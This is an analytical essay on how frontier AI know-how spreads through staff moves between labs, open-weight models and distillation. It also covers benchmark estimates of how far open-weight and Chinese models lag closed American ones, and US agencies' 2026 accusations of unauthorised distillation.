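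### Retraining GPT-4 from inside OpenAI

In an April 2025 conversation about GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. Business Insider contrasted this with the hundreds who originally built it. Deciphr AI's software-generated notes on the recording instead apply the phrase "hundreds of people" to GPT-4.5. GPT-4 may well have needed hundreds too, but the recording is better evidence for the size of the GPT-4.5 project.

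The five to ten people would be OpenAI employees with access to the company's training software, cleaned data, tests and records of what had gone wrong the first time. They would know which design worked and roughly what loss to expect at each stage, so they could tell early if something was broken. Other staff would presumably keep the cluster running, and colleagues who had built GPT-4 could answer questions.

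The estimate therefore measures how much of the know-how OpenAI had stored in software, data and records by 2025. Ten equally skilled engineers at a rival without these resources would first have to rebuild the work of the original hundreds or find substitutes for it. Some substitutes are public, and Hugging Face's guess that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3 is more relevant to outsiders because it is based on using public tools. But Meta had published a detailed report on Llama 3, while OpenAI had disclosed very little about GPT-4.

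OpenAI's figure also came from a quick answer in a conversation, and OpenAI has not published a test of it. Even if the true number were 30, it would be a small fraction of the original team. It is easy to believe that rebuilding a model takes fewer people than building it the first time, because engineers who build a larger system usually automate tasks that people once did by hand.

### Do AI companies have much secret sauce?

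Buck and Anders argue that leading companies do not have much know-how that outsiders lack. They estimate this gap by asking how far into the future an outside researcher would have to see to learn as much as an insider knows. Their answer is about two and a half months, close to the median answer from the company staff they asked.

That number measures how useful inside information is for making AI safe, not a company's lead in building models, and it applies to a researcher who already hears a great deal from friends at the companies. Even if it did apply to building, the lead would be small. At Aschenbrenner's pace of 3.2 times a year, two and a half months of progress in algorithms is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much compute.

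Buck and Anders's main evidence about algorithms is that open models are not far behind closed ones, although the developers of open models have less compute and worse data. If a developer with fewer resources gets almost the same result, its methods can't be much worse. Buck and Anders add that people can learn a good deal from open models about how developers train models, including their use of reinforcement learning. The developers still keep their data mixtures secret, but Buck and Anders doubt that this secrecy matters much.

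This argument depends on how good the open models are, and on whether their developers' own methods made them good. Buck and Anders acknowledge in a note that the developers probably used a lot of distillation, in which case the gap in algorithms is larger than the small gap in capability suggests. Commenters on the post added that developers of open models may concentrate on coding and other popular tests, or let test questions into the training data, so the gap could be wider on other tasks.

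They also name important exceptions. DeepMind's scaling laws and OpenAI's reasoning method were valuable secrets for a time. OpenAI also learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not by itself produce huge gains. Each of these insights can be stated in a sentence or two, and all are now fairly public. Buck and Anders suspect that companies hold fewer such secrets today, but outsiders would not know to ask about the most valuable ones.

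Another objection is that companies now publish less, so the past may be a poor guide. Buck and Anders partly agree. They expect competition to force companies to release models quickly in the near term, which reduces the insiders' advantage. But if a company pulls ahead because AI speeds up its research, it could hold back its best models, and outsiders would learn much less.

Other commenters pointed out that people learn more from running their own experiments than from reading about someone else's. An employee can choose a test, see an odd result and then try something else, whereas an outsider sees only the results that somebody decided to record. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend heavily on experiments, which fits this view, although they also run experiments to find new methods.

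This objection matters more for building models than for the question Buck and Anders set out to answer. A safety researcher may only need to know that a company uses a certain method. Someone leading a training run needs to know what to do when the method fails, and two and a half months of reading would not teach that.

Still, people who stressed how much hidden experience building a frontier model requires have sometimes underestimated outsiders. In the interview Schneider and Hauser published in August 2024, Wang said that no open model came close to the original GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. Five months later, DeepSeek's R1 was close behind o1 on some tests.

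### Last year's model and this year's

The staff in the OpenAI conversation thought five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, while GPT-4.5 had just taken hundreds. This is a rare comparison between rebuilding an old model and building a new one at the same company. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the new model needed at least 20 times as many people. Some of that difference comes from GPT-4.5's greater size, and not all of those hundreds worked on its new parts.

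People who rebuild a model know that the goal is possible and roughly how much compute it takes. They can often wait for cheaper chips and better software, as Meta did before rebuilding GPT-3 as OPT-175B, and they can ignore approaches that nobody adopted. Of the cases with reasonably good figures, OPT-175B is closest to this kind of project. Eleven people built it in 78 days.

Gopher, RoseTTAFold and R1 were more ambitious projects, because their developers were trying to match or beat systems that were still new. All three succeeded at least in part within about seven months. But DeepMind was already scaling up its own language models, Baker's laboratory was the runner-up in its field, and DeepSeek had a strong base model to build R1 on. Public information helped these groups close a gap that was already fairly small. None of the cases shows a group without such experience reaching the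 frontier by reading papers, though groups that tried and failed are less likely to have published anything.

Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need time to use it. Epoch AI gives the example of a three-month training run, during which the leader keeps improving its own models. Fanelli similarly argued that someone who stole GPT-4's weights in 2024 would start two years behind, because OpenAI had finished training the model in 2022.

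The leader also has to solve problems that didn't arise with earlier models. OpenAI's researchers said a shortage of compute had shaped most of their work up to GPT-4. With GPT-4.5, they began to run short of useful data in some areas instead. For another tenfold increase in compute, a speaker quoted in *GPT 4.5* wanted hardware and software that could keep running through failures without constant attention from staff. OpenAI had not yet built this.

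## What moves when researchers change employer

Outsiders who rebuild a model have to rediscover things its developers already know. A company that hires one of those developers can skip some of this work, but only where that person remembers the answer.

### What people take and what they leave

Researchers who change employer take with them their ideas, their judgement and their memory of what failed. An engineer from the GPT-4.5 project, for example, could tell new colleagues to investigate rare crashes and to suspect a single cause behind several kinds of error. Most of the engineer's colleagues would stay at OpenAI, as would the tools its staff used to tell hardware faults from corrupted data. The code, cleaned data and test results would also stay, because contracts and trade-secret law generally forbid staff to take them.

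The resources that researchers leave behind at their old employer can be worth more than the know-how they take with them. The guess that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, for instance, assumed that they still had OpenAI's software, data and records.

Researchers can easily take memories of failed experiments to a new employer, but these memories are awkward to use because the employer can't check the original logs to see whether the idea or the code was at fault. A recruit who only heard about the experiment in a meeting probably doesn't know either.

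If an engineer takes an idea to a rival, both companies have it, but only the rival has the engineer's judgement. The old employer keeps much of its know-how in code and documents, and may not notice what is missing until a training run fails in a way that none of its remaining engineers has seen before.

Some information may move during recruitment, before the person changes employer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires.

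### One team or several individuals

Axios also says that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together for a long time. If so, a company should gain something extra by hiring several members of one team. Five former teammates include up to ten pairs of people who already know how to work together, while five people from different companies may include none.

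The details they remember also work better together. One person may remember a data mixture and another the settings that worked with it. Settings depend on the model, the data and the hardware, as the experience with QK-Clip showed, so good choices from five different companies may not work well in combination.

Former teammates know many of the same things, so a group hired from one team brings fewer distinct ideas than the same number of people with less knowledge in common. Suppose each of five people knows 40 useful ideas. If all five share 30 of these and each person's other ten are known to no one else in the group, together they know 80 (30 + 5 × 10). Five people from different companies who share only ten ideas would know 160 (10 + 5 × 30). A developer that has a working team and wants new ideas may therefore do better to hire individuals, while a developer without one gains more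 from hiring a group.

People often move in groups. Three founding members of Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, went back to OpenAI in January 2026 (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). OpenAI kept the group together by having Metz and Schoenholz report to Zoph. All three had worked at OpenAI before, so they presumably had less to learn about its people and software than other recruits.

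### A study of where AI graduates went

Economists have better data on moves from universities to companies than on moves between AI developers. In a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference paper, *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues studied American companies that hired people trained by leading academics.

They divided AI into ten subfields, including machine learning, robotics and speech. In each, they ranked authors by h-index, which measures how many widely cited papers a researcher has written, and selected roughly the top 0.2 per cent, about 2,000 people in all. Using dissertation records, CVs and laboratory websites, they identified more than 30,000 of these scientists' graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, about 22,000 of them in the United States. They followed these people's careers through LinkedIn and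 a commercial database of job histories, and matched their employers to the accounts of listed companies.

They then estimated an equation of this form:

log *Y* = *α* log *K* + *γ* log *L* + *δ* log *T* + other terms

*Y* is a company's value added (its sales minus the cost of its inputs), *K* is its capital, *L* is its number of employees, and *T* is the cumulative number of these graduates it has employed. The other terms account for research spending and for lasting differences between companies, industries and years. The estimate of *δ* therefore depends mainly on whether, as a company hired more of these graduates, its value added rose by more than expected from its capital and workforce.

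*δ* was 0.279 without capital and employment in the equation. Including them reduced it to 0.108, and adding research spending reduced it to 0.102. So more than half of the apparent benefit arose because companies hiring these graduates were also larger or growing in other ways. Separate estimates of *δ* were 0.130 for manufacturers and 0.086 for information companies.

Baviskar and colleagues take their estimates of 0.062 to 0.13 to mean that doubling the number of graduates raises value added by 6.2 to 13 per cent. This slightly overstates the result, because doubling the number of graduates multiplies value added by 2^*δ*, where *δ* is the estimate, for a gain of about 4.4 to 9.4 per cent. They also write in their abstract that the effects strengthen over time, but the estimates get smaller when the equation uses the number of graduates from one or two years earlier.

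The causal evidence is weaker still. Companies may hire more AI experts because they expect to grow, rather than grow because they hired them. Baviskar and colleagues also compared companies before and after their first AI patent, rather than their first AI hire. They describe their results as preliminary and don't claim to prove that the graduates caused the gains.

Most of the 22,000 have probably never helped train a frontier model, and the company data leave out private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Because *T* is cumulative, the study also can't show what a company loses when people leave. It offers some evidence that experts bring valuable knowledge to a new employer, but it can't be used to estimate how much passes between frontier developers.

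In the career records, the share of graduates in industry who worked at the largest technology companies rose from about 10 per cent in 2010 to 20.9 per cent in 2023. Baviskar and colleagues identified a group of 863 mostly recent graduates with similar careers. About 82 per cent started at one of these companies, and about 82 per cent were at one in the latest record, although members of the group had changed jobs about three times on average. Much of what they learned at work probably stayed within a small set of large employers.

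### Five companies that hired experienced people

Anthropic is the most successful company founded by former staff of a frontier developer. Its founders were OpenAI executives and researchers who left after disagreements over safety, as Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* recounts, and several had worked together on GPT-3. They started the company in 2021 and released their first Claude model to the public in March 2023. By August 2026, Anthropic's models held the top two places on Artificial Analysis's widely used index of AI benchmarks (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

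Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven others, including researchers from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). It released its first Grok model within months and later built Colossus, a cluster of more than 200,000 AI chips. Anthropic started with former colleagues and xAI with a mixed group, yet both reached the frontier, so a team that has already worked together is evidently not essential. But xAI had trouble staying at the frontier, and in March 2026 Musk admitted that its coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

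Meta already had a large AI organisation when it began hiring from rivals in 2025. After the disappointing launch of Llama 4, it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI team. Wang and Zuckerberg then rebuilt the team from scratch, Fortune (2026) reported.

The result was Muse Spark, released in April 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), its researchers had spent nine months rebuilding the pretraining software, model design and data selection. They fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and calculated that the new recipe could match the capability of Llama 4 Maverick, a model from a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, a year of ordinary progress in algorithms would account for a factor of 3.2 in a tenfold gain, leaving a factor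 of about 3 to explain. Knowledge the recruits brought from other companies could explain the rest, but so could Meta's correction of its own mistakes.

Muse Spark came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Life After Llama*. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis concluded Meta had closed the gap to the frontier in one release, but found the model weaker at carrying out work tasks as an agent. It scored 1,427 on one such test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1,676. Four months later, an employee quoted in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) still thought Meta trailed the leaders in model performance and development.

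In a 2024 deal with Adept, Amazon hired Luan and other staff and licensed the startup's models and agent technology, according to GeekWire. The new hires could therefore keep using some of what researchers normally have to leave behind when they change employer. In March 2025, Amazon unveiled their first major product, Nova Act, a model and set of tools for agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. Adept had been building something similar.

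Four of the five Adept co-founders who joined Amazon have since left. One stayed only four months, and two others left after about a year and now work at Meta. But Bryan Silverthorn, another former Adept employee, still leads research on training agent models at Amazon, so Amazon's know-how in this area doesn't depend entirely on the founders, though outsiders can't tell how much they took with them. Luan says that Adept's people and technology now drive work on computer-using agents at every major laboratory. This is a founder's view of his own company, but the moves to Meta show how such knowledge could spread.

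Thinking Machines, Murati's startup, had experienced people and about $2 billion from investors, but struggled to keep its staff. Besides Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, it lost co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta in 2025. Lilian Weng left in 2026, the fourth co-founder to go within a year, and reportedly returned to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman suggest that young companies like this one may also have had trouble getting enough chips for their research.

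Thinking Machines nevertheless trained a large model, Inkling, from scratch and released it in July 2026, about a year and a half after announcing itself. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which about 41 billion are active at a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). The company acknowledged that it was not the strongest model available. Former OpenAI staff could remember what good training data looked like, but they could not bring OpenAI's data with them. In the last phase of training, the company used data generated by other companies' open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

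| Company | People who moved | Compute available | Time to first major model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders from OpenAI | Paid for by investors, later including Google and Amazon | About two years to the first public Claude | Top of the index in August 2026 |
| xAI | Eleven co-founders from several companies | Colossus, eventually more than 200,000 chips | A few months to the first Grok | Reached the frontier, then fell behind |
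| Meta | Wang and researchers from rivals | Very large both before and after the hiring | About nine months of rebuilding | Fourth on the index in April 2026 |
| Amazon | Luan and several dozen others from Adept | Amazon's own data centres | About nine months to Nova Act | A browser agent, not a general frontier model |
| Thinking Machines | Murati and about 20 others from OpenAI | Probably limited at first; later deals with Nvidia and Google | About a year and a half to Inkling | A large open model below the frontier |

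The times are not strictly comparable, because the first Grok and Claude models faced weaker competition than Muse Spark did, and Nova Act had a narrower purpose. But most of these groups took between nine months and two years to produce something important. If efficiency improved 3.2-fold a year, the best recipe at a leaver's old company would have become about 2.4 times as efficient after nine months and about ten times as efficient after two years. A group that only reproduced what it remembered would have finished well behind, so the ones that caught up must also have found new methods themselves or learned them from others.

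### People, money and chips arrive together

Well-known researchers attract investors, investors pay for chips, and chips attract more researchers. This makes it hard to say how much of Anthropic's success came from what its founders had learned at OpenAI. They also had enough money to train one model after another and several years to learn from doing so.

Meta offers the closest comparison with compute plentiful throughout, since it had plenty of chips when it built both Llama 4 and Muse Spark. Between the two models it changed its people and its organisation, and Muse Spark was much better for the compute used. But Meta's researchers also had another year of published work to draw on, including DeepSeek's description of how it trained R1. Wang may also have helped more by settling disputes over research direction than by bringing any particular technique. The case is good evidence that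 chips and money were not enough in 2025, but weaker evidence that know-how brought in from outside caused the improvement.

Experienced people are not enough to build a frontier model either. Axios names five companies that former OpenAI staff founded or lead: Anthropic, Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence, Periodic Labs and Worktrace AI. Only Anthropic has built frontier models. Worktrace automates business operations and Periodic Labs works on AI for science, so neither is a failed attempt to match OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman report that Safe Superintelligence had raised more than $1 billion but had not released a model by January 2026.

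These are also the companies that journalists write about. A small group that left a frontier developer, failed to raise money and broke up would leave little public record, as would recruits whose methods a large company never used in a model. If such failures are common, the five cases make moving know-how look easier than it is.

Companies may not need to hire from the leading American developers. Kahn and Goldman point out that DeepSeek and Moonshot have built models competitive with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google while recruiting from a different pool of people. Their engineers could get the same knowledge from publications, other companies' models and their own experiments. Experienced recruits probably still save a developer time and reduce wasted training runs.

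### SpaceXAI after the departures

If know-how moves with people, a developer that keeps its chips but loses its staff should get worse, or at least slow down. Something close to this happened to xAI in 2026. SpaceX bought the company in February and later renamed it SpaceXAI. By the end of March, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left, including Manuel Kroiss, who had led pretraining. Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Fortune, 2026).

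The Information counted more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok, in addition to the founders, who had left since the acquisition. Some resigned, and the company fired or laid off others. At least seven went to Thinking Machines, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site that summarised the report. The pretraining team lost another leader, Juntang Zhuang, and then more of its members. People close to the company began to ask whether it still intended to develop advanced models.

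The models nevertheless improved. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put the July release 16 points above Grok 4.3. Five weeks later, Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one to two points behind Anthropic's best models. (The August results imply a score of 56 for Grok 4.5, so the index or the measurement had changed slightly in the meantime.)

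SpaceXAI lost one group of experienced people but gained access to another within a few months, so this case doesn't show that the people who left hardly mattered. In April, SpaceX formed a $10 billion partnership with Cursor, a startup that makes AI coding tools, and in August it completed its purchase of the company. The two had been training models together in the meantime, and Grok 4.5 was a joint effort, according to tbreak.

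The new model also had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. If SpaceXAI increased the training text in the same proportion, it used nine times as much compute, by the usual approximation. The extra compute could hide a considerable loss of skill, since a less efficient team can still produce a better model with a much larger training run. SpaceXAI was not short of chips either, since it leased Anthropic and Google part of the capacity it used for Grok 4.5, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

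SpaceXAI kept the departing staff's code and data, and the records of earlier runs. It has not said when it began pretraining Grok 4.5, so the people who left in the spring may have chosen its design or even started the run. Grok 4.6 came so soon after Grok 4.5 because it built on the same work. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) attributes much of the improvement to longer training with new data designed to improve reasoning, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. None of this would have required the company to design a new pretraining run.

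On the day the Cursor purchase closed, two days after the release of Grok 4.6, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. He may have been trying to motivate new employees, but his remark is a reason not to judge the company's position by a benchmark score alone.

The case shows that a developer can lose its founders and many of its researchers and still release a competitive model within half a year, if it keeps its chips and code and can bring in experienced replacements. It doesn't show how a developer would manage without them. A later model would be a better test of whether the new staff can design and complete a large pretraining run. By early September SpaceXAI was preparing Grok 4.7, which Musk said would have 2.1 trillion parameters, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI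 to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*.

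## How quickly followers catch up and why

On 3 December 2026, the most capable model whose weights anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that it was 93 days behind the best closed models, whose weights are private. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Moonshot has recruited from a different pool of people than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it must have gained most of its know-how in ways other than hiring their staff.

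### How analysts measure a lag

Raschka compares models on a scale that Artificial Analysis designed to track progress over time. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. No one had by 3 December, so the lag was then 93 days.

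Several earlier open-weight models had similar lags on release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the idea behind it. A model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's general capability *C* and on the benchmark's difficulty *D* and slope *s*. In its usual form, the equation is

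score = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* scores 50 per cent, and the slope *s* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch fits *C*, *D* and *s* to all the known results at once, so it can compare two models that were tested on partly different benchmarks.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In a separate analysis, it found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

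| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, Epoch's index | July 2026 | About 5 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis's main index | July 2026 | About 1.5 months |
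| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

### Why benchmark lags can mislead

Epoch AI's data support a lag of four, six or almost seven months, depending on the method. The four-month average comes from a lenient test. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch's researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. They counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they required its central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points and a rise in the best score of about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the leaders need almost seven months to gain 8 points.

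The choice of benchmarks affects the measured lag even more. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind on Artificial Analysis's main index and about five months behind on Epoch's, though scaling01 estimated its Epoch score from early results. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was strong at coding. It beat every other model on a test of building web pages, but it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

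Gaps in percentages are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's finding that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 per cent apart. The number of months this represents depends on how fast scores are rising. A gap of a few points can take a long time to close on a test that most models nearly pass.

Epoch gives two reasons to think that its estimated lags are too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models. Anthropic's staff had a version of its Mythos Preview model by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

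All these figures measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present score. A forward-looking lag is the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present score. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace, but the forward-looking lag is longer if the leader has just sped up. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The actual wait may have been shorter. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 in November, and scaling01 had rated Fable 5.1's predecessor, Fable 5, only a point below Mythos Preview. But Raschka uses a different index, so this isn't a clean test of the forecast.

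### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a widening gap

The leading American companies had stopped publishing their methods, so in June 2024 Aschenbrenner expected them to pull years ahead if they kept their secrets. The gap was already wide, as no Chinese model had surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

The gap then narrowed. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which the American think tank SCSP published in October 2026, uses Epoch's index to show that American models led Chinese ones by about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The lead grew to about 9 points by November 2025, the direction Aschenbrenner predicted, but was about 5 when Moonshot released Kimi K3 the following summer. Each of these gaps since R1 equals less than a year of progress at the recent pace.

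The compute figures are harder to reconcile with his forecast. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released just under six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25, or 11 times as many. At Aschenbrenner's pace of 3.2 times a year, six months of ordinary progress in algorithms explains a factor of less than 2. If OpenAI's secrets had reduced the compute it needed by another factor of 10, Moonshot should have needed more compute than OpenAI, but it apparently used far less.

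The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and part of Kimi K2.5's score may come from other companies' models, whose training compute is not included in its total. Aschenbrenner's forecast also depended on secrecy, and he thought the companies' security was poor. Ending publication was not enough to open a gap of several years between released models, but we can't tell from the record what would have happened if nothing had leaked.

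### The parts of a lag

Before a follower can match a new capability, its staff have to learn that a method works, figure out how to implement it, get the compute and run the training. Each step can take months, but a follower can do some of them in parallel or finish them before the leader releases anything.

Learning that a method works can be the slowest part of catching up if the leader keeps quiet about it. OpenAI kept quiet about its reasoning method for about ten months before it released o1. Benchmark lags leave out this period because they are measured from the leader's release.

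Followers have to run experiments to work out how to match a frontier model, and how long that takes depends on how much they already know. Getting the compute takes no time for a company with idle chips but may take years for one that has to build a data centre or get around export controls.

A follower that knows everything the leader knows still needs time to train its model. In Epoch AI's example, a training run takes three months and the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so the leader would gain another 3.5 points before the follower finished. A small lag can therefore exist even if the leader has no secrets.

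A follower can shorten this delay if it already has a good base model and the new method belongs to post-training. This was true of R1 and probably of Moonshot's recent releases. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days. Both intervals gave Moonshot little time to plan, test and pretrain a model of that size. Its engineers must have done most of the work before they saw the model they were about to match, so they already had much of the know-how.

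### Following with a tenth of the compute

Chips are the input most followers lack. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up: inventing better methods faster, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. For each, it asked whether followers would gain more than leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

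Epoch concludes that invention probably favours the leaders, though followers have some advantages. DeepSeek devised a form of attention that saves memory and a kind of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and other developers adopted both. A company short of chips has a strong reason to look for savings and may take risks that a company with a very large training run would avoid. But experiments need compute too, and account for most of what AI companies spend on it. Some methods also save more in larger runs, which favours companies with more compute. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the leaders can usually outbid followers for talent. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

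Magic's pretraining recipe is a partial exception. It needed about one-fiftieth of the compute that DeepSeek's did, so a small company can sometimes find a much more efficient method.

Followers can copy the leaders' work, as they did when they rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and o1. A public success may also persuade rivals to attempt something they had thought too hard, much as other runners soon broke the four-minute mile after Roger Bannister did. But Epoch doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute, partly because knowledge flows both ways. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but OpenAI also hires from universities and smaller companies. The leaders can also read everything that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, while publishing little themselves.

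Training on the leaders' outputs favours followers, since the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. The best-measured example is DeepSeek's use of R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch estimates that this cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on a test of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test. The difference suggests that the gain depends heavily on the subject.

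There is less evidence about distillation across many subjects. Judging by how fast they run, OpenAI's small models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the large models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. From this and a few other cases, Epoch guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several times over but doesn't close it. A reduction of that size could explain most of the difference in compute between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.

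Epoch concludes that followers probably can't make up for having only a tenth of the leaders' compute, though it doesn't rule this out. That has held up so far, since Moonshot has come close to the frontier but not passed it. But the forecast is hard to test because outsiders don't know how much compute Moonshot now has.

### What distillation can and cannot transfer

To distil another company's model, a developer writes a large set of questions and tasks, records the model's answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. The new model learns to give similar answers, but its developer gains very little of the know-how the other company used to make those answers possible. For example, OpenAI may have needed hundreds of failed experiments to teach a model to check its own reasoning, but a developer distilling that model sees only the reasoning in its answers.

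Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Even the larger amount is only 0.3 per cent of the more than 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pretrain its V4 models. This much data can greatly improve a model's skills in post-training, but the developer still has to build the base model.

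The student model also has to be large enough. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. After training on R1's answers, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, one with 7 billion scored 55.5, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse on others. OpenAI's small models, for example, often do poorly on questions that depend on recalling facts.

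Followers also have difficulty with long tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program. Lambert, whose work on post-training Epoch cites, points out that a model usually has to learn these by trial and error in large-scale reinforcement learning. The follower then needs its own practice tasks, software to run them, and engineers who can keep the training stable. Followers can also distil only the models they can access, so if a company keeps its best model for its own staff or a few chosen customers, they have to learn from an older one.

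### The accusations against Chinese developers

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation, as American companies had been doing for months. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, in breach of the terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

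Some details fit that claim poorly. The agencies list the models from which DeepSeek took data for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but it couldn't have used them for the original R1. The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. The two models were announced 37 days apart, so that data could have improved the last stages of training but hardly the pretraining.

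The known volumes of distillation also don't match the companies' results. According to Anthropic figures that SCSP collected, Alibaba accounted for at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, MiniMax for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. If exchanges with Claude mattered most, Alibaba should have been well ahead of Moonshot. However, these are minimum figures from one American company, and they cover different periods. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate gains due to distillation from gains due to Chinese engineering.

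Chinese officials had answered similar charges before September. TechRadar reported that the embassy in Washington denied an earlier round of accusations, stating that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The American agencies agree that the technique is legitimate in itself, but object to the scale and to the use of disguised access to build competing products.

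Sources also disagree about how much distillation helps. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found developers using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. The review confirms that the practice is widespread but doesn't measure its effect.

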